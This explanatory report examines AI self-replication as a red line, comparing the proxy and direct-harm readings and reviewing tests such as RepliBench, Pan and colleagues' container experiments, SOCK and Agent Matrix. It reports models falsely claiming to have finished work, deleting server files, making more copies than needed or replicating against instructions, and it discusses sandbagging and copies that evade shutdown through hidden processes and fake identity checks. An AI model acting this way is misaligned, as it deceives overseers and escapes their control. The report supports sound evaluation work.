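# Autonomous replication as a proxy for general agentic competence versus a harm in itself

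## What autonomous replication is, and two reasons to limit it

Autonomous replication is the process by which an AI system gets working copies of itself running on other computers without human help. Many proposals to limit AI name it as a red line, a limit that no AI system or developer is supposed to cross. Some AI companies have also treated it as a capability threshold, a level of tested ability at which a developer or regulator must do something specified in advance, such as tightening security around the model. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to John von Neumann, who asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself.

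People want to limit autonomous replication for different reasons. Some regard it as a sign that a system has other, more dangerous abilities, while others regard the copies themselves as the danger. The reason for a limit determines which systems exceed it.

### Weights, agents and harnesses

A current AI model is a large file of numbers called weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the weights as the strengths of the connections between the nodes of a neural network. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. Anyone with the trained model's file and enough hardware can then run it, which engineers call inference. During inference, the hardware takes in text and does arithmetic with the weights to produce new text. "Compute" is the usual shorthand for the chips, software and data centres this requires.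 How much compute a model needs depends largely on its size, which developers measure in parameters (roughly, the number of weights). A model with 14 billion parameters can run on a personal computer, but the largest models need specialised servers.

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights, which makes it an open-weight model. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access over the internet. This difference matters for replication because if an agent's "copy" still sends every request to the original developer's server, the developer can switch off the original and the copy together. Pan and colleagues mainly tested models with downloadable weights for this reason.

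A model alone only produces text. It becomes an agent that can act on a computer when someone adds a harness (called "scaffolding" in older papers), which is software that gives the model tools, memory and repeated turns. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) describe this loop in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, a report from the testing organisation METR. The harness sends the model a goal and a list of possible actions, and the model writes which action it has selected. The harness carries out that action, perhaps by running a command or opening a web page, then adds the result to the model's input and prompts the model for the next step. A better harness can make the same model considerably more capable, so one agent's failure on a test does not establish the limit of what the underlying model could do.

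Copying an agent means copying more than its weights. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists three components: the weights, the harness, and the prompts that hold the agent's instructions.

### Three things called replication

Writers on AI use "replication" for three events that differ enormously in difficulty.

The easiest is **copying a file**. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model copies its weights, and an agent that can run basic commands can do the same. This can be a serious security problem if the weights were meant to stay secret, but the copy does nothing until a person or program runs it.

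**Autonomous replication** proper requires a working copy. Pan and colleagues define it as an AI system creating, by itself, a running and separate copy with the same functions on a device it can access. In their experiments the agent had to get through the target device's login, transfer the code and weights, install any missing software, start the model, and then start the agent program so that the copy could take instructions. The copy also had to keep working without the original. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses much the same definition, in which the weights, application code and software environment all reach other machines without human supervision. By this standard the ability is already fairly common, since Pan and colleagues found it in 11 of the 32 systems they tested.

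**Self-sustaining replication** is harder still. It means replication outside the laboratory in which the copies multiply at least as fast as people remove them. Each copy needs hardware, so it must either earn money to pay for it or break into someone else's machines and stay unnoticed. Meanwhile, cloud providers close suspicious accounts, owners wipe infected machines, and engineers fix the weaknesses that let the copies in. If each copy produces on average less than one successor before someone deletes it, the population dies out.

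The term autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) dates from 2023 and names the ability that this last kind of replication calls for. Kinniment and colleagues say that a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following on its own:

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by crime online;
- turn that income, or whatever else it has, into more compute;
- install its own weights and harness on new machines, and improve itself;
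- recognise when a strategy has failed and switch to another.

Only one item on that list concerns copying. The list also omits breaking out of the developer's control, which a newcomer might expect it to include. Kinniment and colleagues left this out because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already been stolen or leaked, in which case the system would have nothing to break out of.

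*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues), a set of 86 tasks from the UK AI Security Institute, shows most clearly how far a working copy is from a lasting population. The tasks cover four domains: obtaining resources, getting hold of the model's weights, replicating onto compute, and persisting there long term. The five models tested could rent cloud servers, write programs that spread themselves and extract weights from behind simple security. They struggled to pass the identity checks that financial and cloud services impose on new customers, and to set up copies robust enough to last. Black and colleagues concluded that these models posed no credible threat of self-replication, while Pan and colleagues, testing other models, concluded that self-replication had already arrived. Much of the disagreement comes from their different definitions, since an agent can start a copy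 on a machine it can already reach and still have no means of paying for the next one.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed the evidence on systems available up to mid-2025. They graded the case for autonomous replication as "speculative" because one of their two studies gave weak evidence that systems had the ability and the other gave weak evidence that they did not. Those systems are now old, and the grade describes the quality of the evidence, not how likely the danger is. Still, as late as October 2026, Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, listed "full escape" by an AI system as still hypothetical, but counted break-ins and break-outs by AI agents as events that had already happened.

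### Two readings of the same line

On the **proxy reading**, replication matters because it indicates other dangerous abilities. To replicate, an agent has to find a server, pay for it, install complicated software and recover from whatever goes wrong. This seems to require general agentic competence, meaning the ability to carry out long and varied tasks unsupervised, including earning money and obtaining compute. An agent with that competence could presumably do many other things, so replication serves as a convenient test. Part of the test's appeal in 2023 was the hope that an agent that failed it would be too weak to be dangerous in other ways. The proxy reading doesn't require the copying itself to be harmful, so its supporters could stop drawing a line at replication if it turned out to be a narrow trick or if somebody devised a better test of general competence.

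On the **direct-harm reading**, replication matters because uncontrolled copies could themselves lead to catastrophe. Kinniment and colleagues argue that once a system can multiply outside human control, anyone assessing its risks has to consider what it might accomplish with years of running time and thousands or millions of copies. The copies could spend their earnings on becoming more numerous or faster, and even unsophisticated crimes, such as ransomware and blackmail, could do great damage at that scale. The feared outcome is what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A better test of competence could not replace a limit on replication, because it would not remove the copies.

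Fever is a fair comparison. A doctor usually cares about a raised temperature as a sign of infection, but a high enough temperature is dangerous whatever the cause, and the two concerns can call for different treatment. (Some red-line statements seem to rest on neither concern but on an approval reading, in which the wrong lies in copying without human permission, whatever the system's ability.)

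For most systems, the two readings lead to the same conclusion. On either reading, a chatbot that cannot install software is not a concern, while an agent that can run a business, rent its own servers and evade a shutdown is. The conclusions differ for a system that is good at copying itself and bad at nearly everything else.

Suppose a small open-weight model, running on a single good graphics card, gets itself and its harness working on another machine in a third of its attempts. Suppose also that testers examine its other abilities and find very little. It cannot hold down paid work, loses track of any task longer than an hour, and gives up when a website requires identification. On the proxy reading, the replication result is a false alarm and the model should pass, because replication was supposed to stand in for abilities that are hard to observe, and the testers have looked for those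 abilities directly and found them missing.

On the direct-harm reading, the testers still need to ask whether the copies would spread faster than people could remove them. The model's general incompetence, including its poor performance at paid work, does not settle that. Computer worms have no general competence, yet some have spread widely, and far more of the world's machines can run a small model than a large one. The model passes on this reading as well if owners would delete the copies faster than new ones appeared, and fails otherwise.

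The example is only partly invented. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, success rates started at about 10% for models with 14 billion parameters. Air and colleagues reported a 33% success rate for a model with 27 billion parameters, excluding runs in which the model refused. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic warned that small models might be months away from replicating on small devices. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes the company's concern that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". This is an argument about direct harm, and it does not depend on how clever the model is. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), models with under 30 billion parameters could replicate in Anthropic's tests but struggled to complete the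 entire process, so the warning concerns the near future.

### Ability, conduct and development

Every limit has a reason and an object, the thing it restricts. Statements about replication have three different objects and often switch between them.

A limit on **ability** concerns what a system could do if someone told it to. Testers can check it before release, and a system can breach it without ever copying itself outside a test. Air and colleagues distinguish ability from propensity, which is whether a system tries to replicate. To test ability alone, Kinniment and colleagues had a human overseer replace a model's refusals with a sentence agreeing to do the task, then continued the run. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the international debate on red lines as mostly concerned with limits on ability, which require a developer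 to show before release that a model lacks some dangerous capability. The laws in the countries it covers tend to restrict how people use AI instead.

A limit on **conduct** restricts what a system does, so a system that could replicate but never did would comply. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), for example, includes the rule that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves". Its contributors, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, apply such rules to the system's behaviour even when a human has asked for the forbidden act.

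A limit on **development** restricts what people may build or study. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would restrict research into more powerful training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across unmonitored sites. A laboratory could violate those terms even if no AI system had done anything.

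The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations in September 2025, mixes conduct, ability and development. Its organisers list self-replication under AI "behaviors", which suggests conduct, but explain behaviours as what AI systems "can do", which is ability. Their example is a ban on the "development and deployment" of systems that can replicate without explicit human authorisation. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, from a 2024 meeting of Chinese and Western scientists in Beijing, is also inconsistent, though less so. Its signatories propose red lines "in AI development" but phrase the one on replication as a rule about AI systems.

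The choice of what to limit has practical consequences, as the small model shows. A limit on ability applies to the model as soon as the test results come in. A limit on conduct applies only once the model makes a copy of itself in the world, and by then the weights may be on machines that nobody is watching. A limit on development applies to the people who trained it, who cannot recall an open-weight model after release. The proxy reading fits most naturally with a limit on ability, since a proxy is a kind of test result. The direct-harm reading is primarily about conduct, but if the harm is hard to reverse, a penalty afterwards comes too late, so supporters of this reading have good reason to want limits on ability or development as well.

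The wording of a red line therefore does not by itself reveal whether replication is limited as a proxy for general competence or as a harm in itself. Three questions need separate answers. The first is how well each reason holds up, which depends on whether replication tests track general competence and whether a population of copies could grow and do serious harm. The second is which reason the red-line statements and company rules assume. The third is where the line should be drawn under each reason.

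## How failing to replicate was meant to rule out other dangers

Replication became a test of danger in 2023, largely through the work of ARC Evals, a small team at the Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and it wanted a short, checkable reason to believe that a given model would not cause a catastrophe. The team gave an example on its home page: "This AI model can't autonomously replicate." Although this claim is not about weapons, hacking or propaganda, the team thought it could be a key part of the case that a model was unlikely to pose catastrophic risks.

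That inference depends on a fairly rigorous argument about runaway copies and on a much less rigorous claim about how catastrophes happen.

### A danger that nobody could test directly

In 2023, a researcher at ARC Evals set out the argument about runaway copies in a rough note that did not represent the organisation's views. The argument starts from a system that acts outside human control, earns its own money and improves itself. Nobody knows how to set an upper limit on the harm such a system could do. If it captured a small share of the world's cybercrime or outsourced work, it might have billions of dollars to spend. It might lack the moral restraint that holds most people back, and it could choose to get better at whatever would do the most damage, such as designing biological weapons. The researcher therefore looked for a way to show that a given model could not get into this position.

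The obvious experiment is out of the question. No laboratory can let a model loose to find out whether police forces and cloud companies manage to shut it down, or wait while it amasses a fortune. So the researcher proposed testing something easier, and made each simplification in the model's favour:

- The system only has to go from one copy to a few. Testers assume that anything able to do this could go on to make many more.
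- It only has to be plausibly hard to shut down, either because it hides its traces well or because it can get compute from several different kinds of source.
- It has to cope with the changes an ordinary year brings, such as a bank tightening its identity checks, but not with upheavals, such as every bank in the world demanding that customers appear in person.
- Where a real trial would be unsafe or illegal, testers simulate it and make the conditions kinder than reality.

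This leaves a threshold that a tester could at least try to apply. The system starts in an unmonitored data centre with internet access, some money, and a copy of its own weights and harness. It meets the threshold if it can fund and create replicas that begin with roughly the same resources.

Judging even this takes a lot of money and many debatable decisions, so the researcher sketched tasks with clear outcomes to stand in for it. Some were so basic that almost any system at the threshold should manage them: opening an email account and a cloud account, creating a Bitcoin wallet, installing GPT-J (a small open-weight model), and fixing a minor bug in its own browsing tool. Others were borderline, including building a booking website for a freelance client who was offering about $2,000, stealing a simulated student's password with a fraudulent email, and renting a new server without leaving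 a trail back to the old one. A system at the threshold might fail any one of these borderline tasks, but it would be very unlikely to fail them all. A developer could then promise that nobody would be able to use any of its models to build an agent that passed more than some fraction of the borderline tasks, with half as the researcher's suggested limit.

Laid out in order, the argument runs backwards from the danger:

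1. To do unlimited harm outside human control, a system must be able to keep itself running and multiply while people try to stop it.
2. A system that can do this against real opposition can also do it on a small scale in favourable conditions.
3. A system that can do it on a small scale can open an account and install a model.
4. So a model that cannot open an account or install a model cannot do unlimited harm outside human control.

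Each link in the argument has the form "if a model is dangerous, it can do this", so only a failure is conclusive. The researcher pointed out that a model that passes every basic task might still be unable to earn any money. In the note, a worrying score was therefore a reason to investigate further before judging whether the model was dangerous.

The tasks are clearly a proxy for copies of a model multiplying beyond anyone's control, which supporters of the direct-harm reading also fear. The argument measures models by a path to harm, which may be why people have moved so easily from one reading to the other. This also limits the conclusion, because a model that fails the tasks will not multiply out of control, but someone might still use it to do terrible harm.

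### From runaway copies to danger in general

To treat a failure to replicate as ruling out catastrophe in general, one has to believe that most catastrophes involve replication. Beth Barnes, who ran ARC Evals, made this claim in a 2023 talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*. She said her team had gone through the most plausible ways the next few generations of models could cause an existential catastrophe. Many of these shared a stage in which the model gains power, makes more copies of itself, becomes hard to shut down and spreads across the internet.

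She also thought this stage came early. Some people feared that an AI system would repeatedly redesign itself, becoming much more capable each time and at increasing speed. Barnes argued that it ought to be able to make a trivial change to its own harness before it could do that. Text-davinci-003, then one of the most capable public models, was not about to redesign itself. When her team asked it to add a reminder of how much text it could still take in, one copy searched the relevant file, got an empty result, reported finding matches and wrote a summary of them. The model also tended to delete all the files on its server.

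Barnes acknowledged that some dangers did not fit the pattern. A model skilled only in biology might help someone build a weapon even if it could not use a computer competently. A chatbot with millions of users might influence them all in the same direction despite being useless as an agent. Her claim covered many routes to catastrophe, and she said she wanted other people to work on the rest.

Within a year or so, some people were discussing replication mainly as a threat in its own right. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) called for a non-proliferation treaty and estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to replicate, hide and resist shutdown would set off a gradual and irreversible loss of control. The replies to that post openly discuss what the test had been for.

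Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that he believed the opposite and did not find escaped copies very threatening at anything near human ability. He said that ARA had entered the discussion mainly as a benchmark, "something that roughly correlates with other threat models" and is easier to measure. He thought people had since lost sight of the difference between a benchmark and a threat model. Ngo added that "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, the head of the Alignment Research Center and an adviser to ARC Evals, regretted how far others now treated ARA as a threat model. This last claim is Ngo's report of a private conversation.

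Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, agreed with most of this but thought the test could show more. He thought that ruling out ARA was a fairly natural way to "mostly rule out relatively direct danger", and he called ARA a reasonable threshold for roughly bounding danger. Ngo replied that he had meant this by a benchmark: "maybe I should have described it as a proxy instead."

If the ability to replicate only correlates with danger, failing the test makes danger somewhat less likely and passing makes it somewhat more likely. If it sets an upper limit on how dangerous a model can be, failing the test nearly rules out serious danger. ARC Evals needed such a limit because it wanted to be able to tell the public that a model was safe to build or release.

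Ngo and Greenblatt also gave different reasons for thinking that the bound held. Ngo thought ARA was "just quite a low bar". He argued that most people could do what it takes to buy compute, whereas the attacks he took seriously required hacking at or above expert level, so a model that could not replicate would be far from able to carry them out. Greenblatt thought the bar was higher, at about the level of a decent software engineer, and Ngo conceded that he was probably right. Greenblatt's reason had more to do with self-improvement. Once a model can replicate, he argued, it needs only a moderate ability to improve itself before the situation looks frightening, and testers would struggle to rule out that ability because a model could improve itself in so many ways.

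Hjalmar Wijk, who had worked on ARC Evals' first test, then put the safety argument in its strongest form. He wrote that if a model clearly could not do the security work needed to avoid an easy shutdown, that was fairly strong evidence that it could not pose a threat. Greenblatt objected that a model might do serious damage from inside the company that built it, using the access its developers had given it, without having to survive on its own. Wijk agreed that he had "made too broad a claim". He had meant only that such a model would pose no threat as an independent agent outside its developers' control.

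This concession returns the inference to its form in the 2023 note. A model's inability to survive outside is good evidence that it will not do harm from there. Whether it is also evidence against harm by other routes depends on whether those routes require the same skills.

### The first test

Kinniment and colleagues ran the first published test of this kind. Barnes (2023) announced the results in *ARC Evals new report* by early August 2023, and the usually cited version followed in December. The researchers built four agents from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4 and gave each the same 12 tasks, which they chose to be easier than ARA itself.

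Nine of the 48 runs succeeded, covering only four of the 12 tasks: finding a password in the computer's files, listing the ten most-read BBC articles, looking up a figure on Wikipedia, and making a phone call through an online service. No agent completed any of the other eight. Three of those closely resembled the actual work of replication: installing GPT-J on a rented server, writing a new language-model agent, and making the agent restart automatically with its machine. The remaining five were creating a Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture, finding the email addresses of a company's new employees, retraining a small model to handle longer texts, and stealing a student's university password.

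The password theft is an example of how the agents failed. They had to research a student who had volunteered to play the victim, design a fake login page, put it online, and send a convincing message from a believable address. The researchers did not allow emails to anyone outside their own organisation. The agents sometimes drafted a message and built part of a website, but they made serious mistakes, and no run produced a working attack.

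Kinniment and colleagues thought it unlikely that casual users of Claude or GPT-4 could create a dangerous autonomous agent, but they warned that their results put no upper limit on what the models could do. The warning was justified. Two of the agents ran on versions of GPT-4 that differed in their final training, and the later version completed three tasks that the earlier one had not. OpenAI had aimed that training at making the model more helpful and less harmful, without trying to improve its ability to replicate.

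An outsider soon did a little better as well. *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents* describes a similar GPT-4 agent that one reader wrote and ran on a laptop. It completed all four tasks that the original agents had managed, and it also created the Bitcoin wallet. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the reader could edit the agent's commands before they ran and had reworded the password task after the agent objected to it on ethical grounds. The agent also did worse than one of the originals at installing GPT-J. Even so, one person working alone had roughly matched the professionals, which suggests that the professionals had not drawn out the model's full abilities.

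A similar complaint appeared in the comments on *ARC Evals new report*. A reader gave ChatGPT the dog-counting task, passed back only the error messages, and got a reasonable count. The team replied that it had never claimed GPT-4 could not count dogs, only that its example agents had not done so in a single attempt. It added that solving parts of a task with a person's help is very different from completing it alone, because agents often came close and then failed on something small. The reader still thought the team should have asked whether any agent could ever do the task, rather than whether its own agent would.

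For the purpose of ruling out danger, the reader was asking the better question, since a thief who stole the weights would be free to write a better harness. But "ever" sets the standard too high. METR took this up in March 2024 in an example protocol for testing autonomous abilities. Its tasks are mostly routine ones that a model would have to perform reliably, dozens of times in a row, in order to gather resources and become hard to shut down. One success in ten attempts is of little use for that. An agent that succeeds at each step 90% of the time has only about an 8% chance of getting through 24 steps without an error. (This assumes that the steps are independent and that a single error is fatal. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again will do much better, which is why adaptation is part of ARA.)

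### When a failure is reassuring

Whether a failed replication test says much about other dangers depends on several conditions, and none of them holds automatically.

Failing to replicate rules out another harm only if that harm requires the skills that replication requires. This is plausible for a months-long campaign of fraud or hacking, in which an agent has to manage accounts, money, servers and setbacks. It is false for the cases Barnes set aside. METR's longer list of dangers that its protocol would miss includes models that help many more people to start an epidemic, models that flood public life with convincing fakes, and a model that is extraordinarily persuasive but poor at using a computer. METR tested for general skill first because it expected the first dangerous autonomous models to be "quite general", at least across work done on a computer, and the whole inference depends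 on that forecast. Greenblatt's case of a model doing damage inside its own company raises a different problem. Such a model may well be a capable agent, but it doesn't need to earn money or get past an identity check, because its developer supplies the servers. It could therefore fail a replication test because of tasks that make no difference to the harm.

To serve as a warning, replication also has to come before the other dangers, and early enough for people to react. If Ngo is right that serious attacks require far more skill than replication does, the first model to pass a replication test gives plenty of warning, but many of the models that pass will be unable to carry out such attacks. If Greenblatt is right that little more skill is needed, a pass is stronger evidence of danger but leaves less time to react. The warning also depends on how often developers test. Barnes proposed testing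 versions of the model saved at close intervals during training, so that no large jump in ability could happen unobserved.

METR tried to build in a safety margin. It scored models by time horizon, the length of task a model can handle, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR judged that if a model scored below one hour, keeping it, releasing it or training a successor with up to four times the compute was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. It called this "very conservative" and gave no figure for models above that threshold because it did not think it could defend one.

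A failure to replicate is also weak evidence unless the testers have gotten the model to perform as well as it can. METR's rule of thumb was to ask whether another team could quickly and predictably get better results. If a developer's own team spent a month trying to improve the model's performance and found no large improvement, METR considered that "moderately good evidence" that nobody else would find one without great effort. But the team might have missed a simple trick, and general progress in building agents might later make a difficult improvement easy. Such progress is a particular concern for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot recall it.

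A model's failure can also be misleading without anyone cheating. Developers usually train their models to be helpful assistants, and METR noted that such models tend to do badly at long tasks on their own. A company that makes no special effort to draw out its model's abilities will therefore get a reassuring score. METR's answer was to have outsiders do or check that work, or at least to require the company to state publicly that it had tried its best.

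A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. To address this, Barnes proposed training the model on the test tasks for a reasonably long time. To keep failing, the model would have to prevent that training from improving its performance, which she thought only a nearly superintelligent model could do. Her argument, made in a talk, is reasonable but is not an experimental result.

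Finally, replication must require more than a narrow trick. This condition mainly affects how to interpret a pass, since otherwise a model that is good at copying itself but bad at nearly everything else would also pass. That would undermine a rule that bans every model able to replicate on the ground that such models must be generally dangerous, but not the 2023 note, which never treated a pass as proof.

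METR's scoring method can hide uneven performance across short and long tasks. The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels, each covering tasks four times as long as the level below, and adds up the model's success rates across the levels to get a total, L. The time horizon in hours is then 4 to the power of L, divided by 60. In one of METR's examples, an ordinary agent completes 94% of tasks lasting several minutes, half of those lasting a few hours, and none lasting a week. Its total is about 3.3, which gives a horizon of 1.7 hours. Another agent completes only 70% of the several-minute tasks but 20% of the month-long ones. Its total is 3.7 and its horizon 2.8 hours, so it ranks higher despite being less reliable on short tasks. METR advised treating such a score as misleading and finding out what had produced it.

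### An invented example

A made-up example shows how much these conditions matter. Suppose that 20% of 1,000 models are dangerous in some way that testers cannot observe directly. 95% of the dangerous models pass a replication test, and 30% of the harmless ones also pass because they are good at installing software.

Of the 200 dangerous models, 190 pass and 10 fail. Of the 800 harmless ones, 240 pass and 560 fail. A model that fails therefore has a 1.8% chance of being dangerous (10 of 570), less than a tenth of the 20% chance before the test. A model that passes has a 44% chance (190 of 430), roughly double the original, though more than half of the models that pass are still harmless.

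The general formula is Bayes' rule. If p is the share of models that are dangerous, s the share of dangerous models that pass, and f the share of harmless models that pass, then

chance of danger after a failure = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose instead that the testers are careless and their harness is poor, so that only 60% of the dangerous models pass, while the harmless models' results stay the same. The dangerous models now account for 80 failures instead of 10, and the chance that a model that fails is dangerous rises to 12.5%. That chance was 20% before the test, so a developer who announced that its model had failed would be telling the public very little.

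A narrow trick for replicating causes a different problem. In the example of the careful testers, a recipe for replication might spread so widely that 80% of the harmless models could follow it.

| Invented case | Dangerous models that pass | Harmless models that pass | Chance of danger after a failure | Chance of danger after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful testing | 95% | 30% | 1.8% | 44% |
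| Careless testing | 60% | 30% | 12.5% | 33% |
| Replication by a narrow trick | 95% | 80% | 5.9% | 23% |

In the last case, a pass is almost uninformative, since it raises the chance of danger only from 20% to 23%. A failure is still somewhat reassuring, but only 170 of the 1,000 models fail, so it can reassure few developers.

Dangers that do not need replication skills make a failed test weaker evidence of safety, just as careless testing does. If a quarter of the dangerous models could give excellent advice on weapons but could not install a program, and the rest passed at the old rate of 95%, about 71% of dangerous models would pass. The chance of danger after a failure would then be about 9%, however skilled the testers were.

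The starting share of dangerous models matters too. If it rose from 20% to 60% as models became more capable, a model that failed the same careful test, with the same pass rates, would have a 9.7% chance of being dangerous instead of 1.8%. A failure that was good enough grounds for releasing a model in one year could therefore be inadequate a few years later.

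## What replication tests measure and how well they track general competence

That example used invented pass rates. Real pass rates depend heavily on what an agent has to do to pass, which varies across four replication tests published in 2025. In one, the agent has to open its own cloud account. In another, it receives a login and a nearly empty machine. In a third, copying a program into the folder it is already in counts as a success. Whether replication tracks general competence therefore depends partly on which level a test requires: copying a file, autonomous replication or self-sustaining replication.

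### RepliBench, domain by domain

Black and colleagues published RepliBench in April 2025. They worked backward from an agent that has copied itself across the internet to what it would have needed at each stage. This gave them four domains, which they divided into 20 task families containing 86 tasks. The paper's abstract gives 86 tasks and five models, but the text of the article announcing the benchmark gives 65 tasks and seven models.

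In the first domain, obtaining resources, an agent might have to open an account with Amazon's cloud service, set up a Bitcoin wallet and send a payment, or talk simulated people into handing over money. Black and colleagues found that the models were good at tasks with a clear interface, such as navigating cloud providers' websites, choosing suitably sized servers and handling cryptocurrency. The models also sometimes got money out of the simulated people. But they failed completely at the "know your customer" check that financial services use, where an agent has to produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie. Many tried to draw the card from scratch with a basic graphics library. The researchers expected better results soon, because image generators had improved since they ran the test.

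In the second domain, the agent has to move a model's weights to another server past defences of varying strength, including encryption. The models could get past simple defences but struggled with more realistic ones.

They also had trouble with the last two domains, replicating onto compute and persisting there. One replication task requires the agent to install a model and an agent program across a network of machines, and the copy must then do the same. One persistence task requires the agent to build a system for controlling many machines remotely.

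The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest variants counted. These scores are less impressive than they look. Black and colleagues used a measure called pass@10, which is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only once in every 15 attempts reaches 50%:

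1 − (1 − 0.067)^10 ≈ 0.5.

An agent with that success rate at each of four stages, and no retries, would complete all four about once in 50,000 runs. Generous scoring makes sense for ruling replication out, because a model that fails ten times in a row probably lacks the ability. It is much too lenient for showing that a model can replicate, but Black and colleagues argued only that a model that cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate.

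A low score can understate what a model is able to do, because some failures may reflect unwillingness. Some models reported finishing when they had done nothing. Others identified the environment as a simulation and then refused to continue, and some skipped steps that seemed ethically dubious.

Scores have risen quickly since 2023. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, gives results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The models were still better at obtaining money and compute than at installing copies and keeping them running. AISI warned in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

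RepliBench covers most of the skills that self-sustaining replication requires, but it tests them separately. It also uses simulated services where possible, so no real bank or cloud company is trying to stop the agent.

### A complete copy on a prepared machine

Pan and colleagues tested the whole process of making a copy, but they removed most of the obstacles. The group announced in December 2024 that AI systems had passed the red line on self-replication, and in March 2025 it reported on a much larger set of models.

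The original agent and its copy ran in separate containers, a lightweight kind of virtual machine, on one laboratory server. The agent's instructions included the web address for requesting a new container and the required ID and password, so it could obtain a machine by sending two correctly written web requests. It then had to set up and start the copy, which included noticing that the list of required software was incomplete. Agents had 40 minutes for this, or two hours if they ran on larger models. A tester then greeted the copy to check that it answered.

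The most successful models were Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411, with 123 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with about a quarter as many. Each copied itself in seven of ten attempts. With so few attempts, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Pan and colleagues also reported some successes on machines with missing software, a restricted network or too little disk space, which is evidence of a modest ability to adapt.

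OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that their models could do only a few replication tasks. Pan and colleagues thought the companies had not drawn out their models' full abilities. Pan and colleagues used a harness that made the model state what it still lacked and plan three steps ahead before each action. The harness may have helped, but the tests also differed. For example, OpenAI's included setting up a Bitcoin wallet, while Pan and colleagues gave the agent its login details.

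Pan and colleagues showed autonomous replication under favorable conditions. The two containers shared one physical computer, so the copy had not reached another machine. Their test did not cover paying for hardware or staying hidden. It also did not require the copy to make a further copy, which one of RepliBench's tasks does require.

### Two tests that require little skill

*SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models five short tasks. The agent had to copy its own code into the current folder, start a new process, leave a hidden process running, schedule a program to restart at intervals, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. Only the last task involves another machine, and the copy does not have to run there. Each container had about 2 gigabytes of memory and 1 gigabyte of disk space, far too little for the weights of models like these. In this report's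 terms, *SOCK* tests file copying and some skill at keeping programs running.

The models completed 26 of the 40 tasks, but their scores did not track general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.5 passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 passed only two. GPT-5 very likely had the skill to schedule a program. Luck may have played a part, since each model had one attempt at each task, and some models might also refuse a task that involves hiding a process.

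Raizada and colleagues combined success, speed, stealth and economy into an overall score out of 100, but that score is unreliable. Under their formula, a failed task earns at most half credit, and the limit of one generation of copies caps every task at about 78. The overall score is the geometric mean of the five task scores, so a model that fails three tasks can score at most

78 × 0.5^(3/5) ≈ 51.

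Their results nevertheless put Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which failed three tasks, in a tie for first with a score of 52.76. The number of tasks passed is the safer figure to use.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, focused more on what agents choose to do. They tested 21 models on Kubernetes, software that companies use to run many copies of a program across a group of machines. In one scenario, the agent runs an online service slowed by too many users. Nobody tells the agent to replicate, but it can have Kubernetes make more copies of its service with a single command.

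This requires so little skill that success rates barely distinguish strong models from weak ones. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters replicated in 80% or 90% of trials, depending on whether it reasoned before acting, and several much larger models replicated in every trial. The models' behaviour differed much more. Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both replicated in all ten trials, but the Qwen model made more copies than it needed every time, for a total of 66, while Claude never did and made 20 in total. When the instructions prohibited using the cluster's resources, the replication rate of OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 90% to 20%, while Qwen3-32b still replicated in 90% of trials.

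Zhang and colleagues concluded that replication success is "a poor proxy for actual risk". By risk they meant making unnecessary copies, in this case on machines that the operator controls and can switch off. The finding concerns how agents behave, and it is little evidence of whether an agent that can replicate is also capable of other dangerous things.

| Test | What the agent has to do | Level of replication tested |
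|---|---|---|
| RepliBench (Black and colleagues) | Complete separate tasks involving money, weights, installation and persistence, many with simulated services | Parts of self-sustaining replication |
| Pan and colleagues | Start a working copy in a container, using login details from the researchers | Autonomous replication |
| SOCK (Raizada and colleagues) | Copy its code, and start or schedule programs | Copying a file |
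| Agent Matrix (Zhang and colleagues) | Decide whether to use a command that makes more copies | Autonomous replication, with Kubernetes doing the copying |

None of these tests measures self-sustaining replication as a whole.

### Why two studies with the same marks disagree

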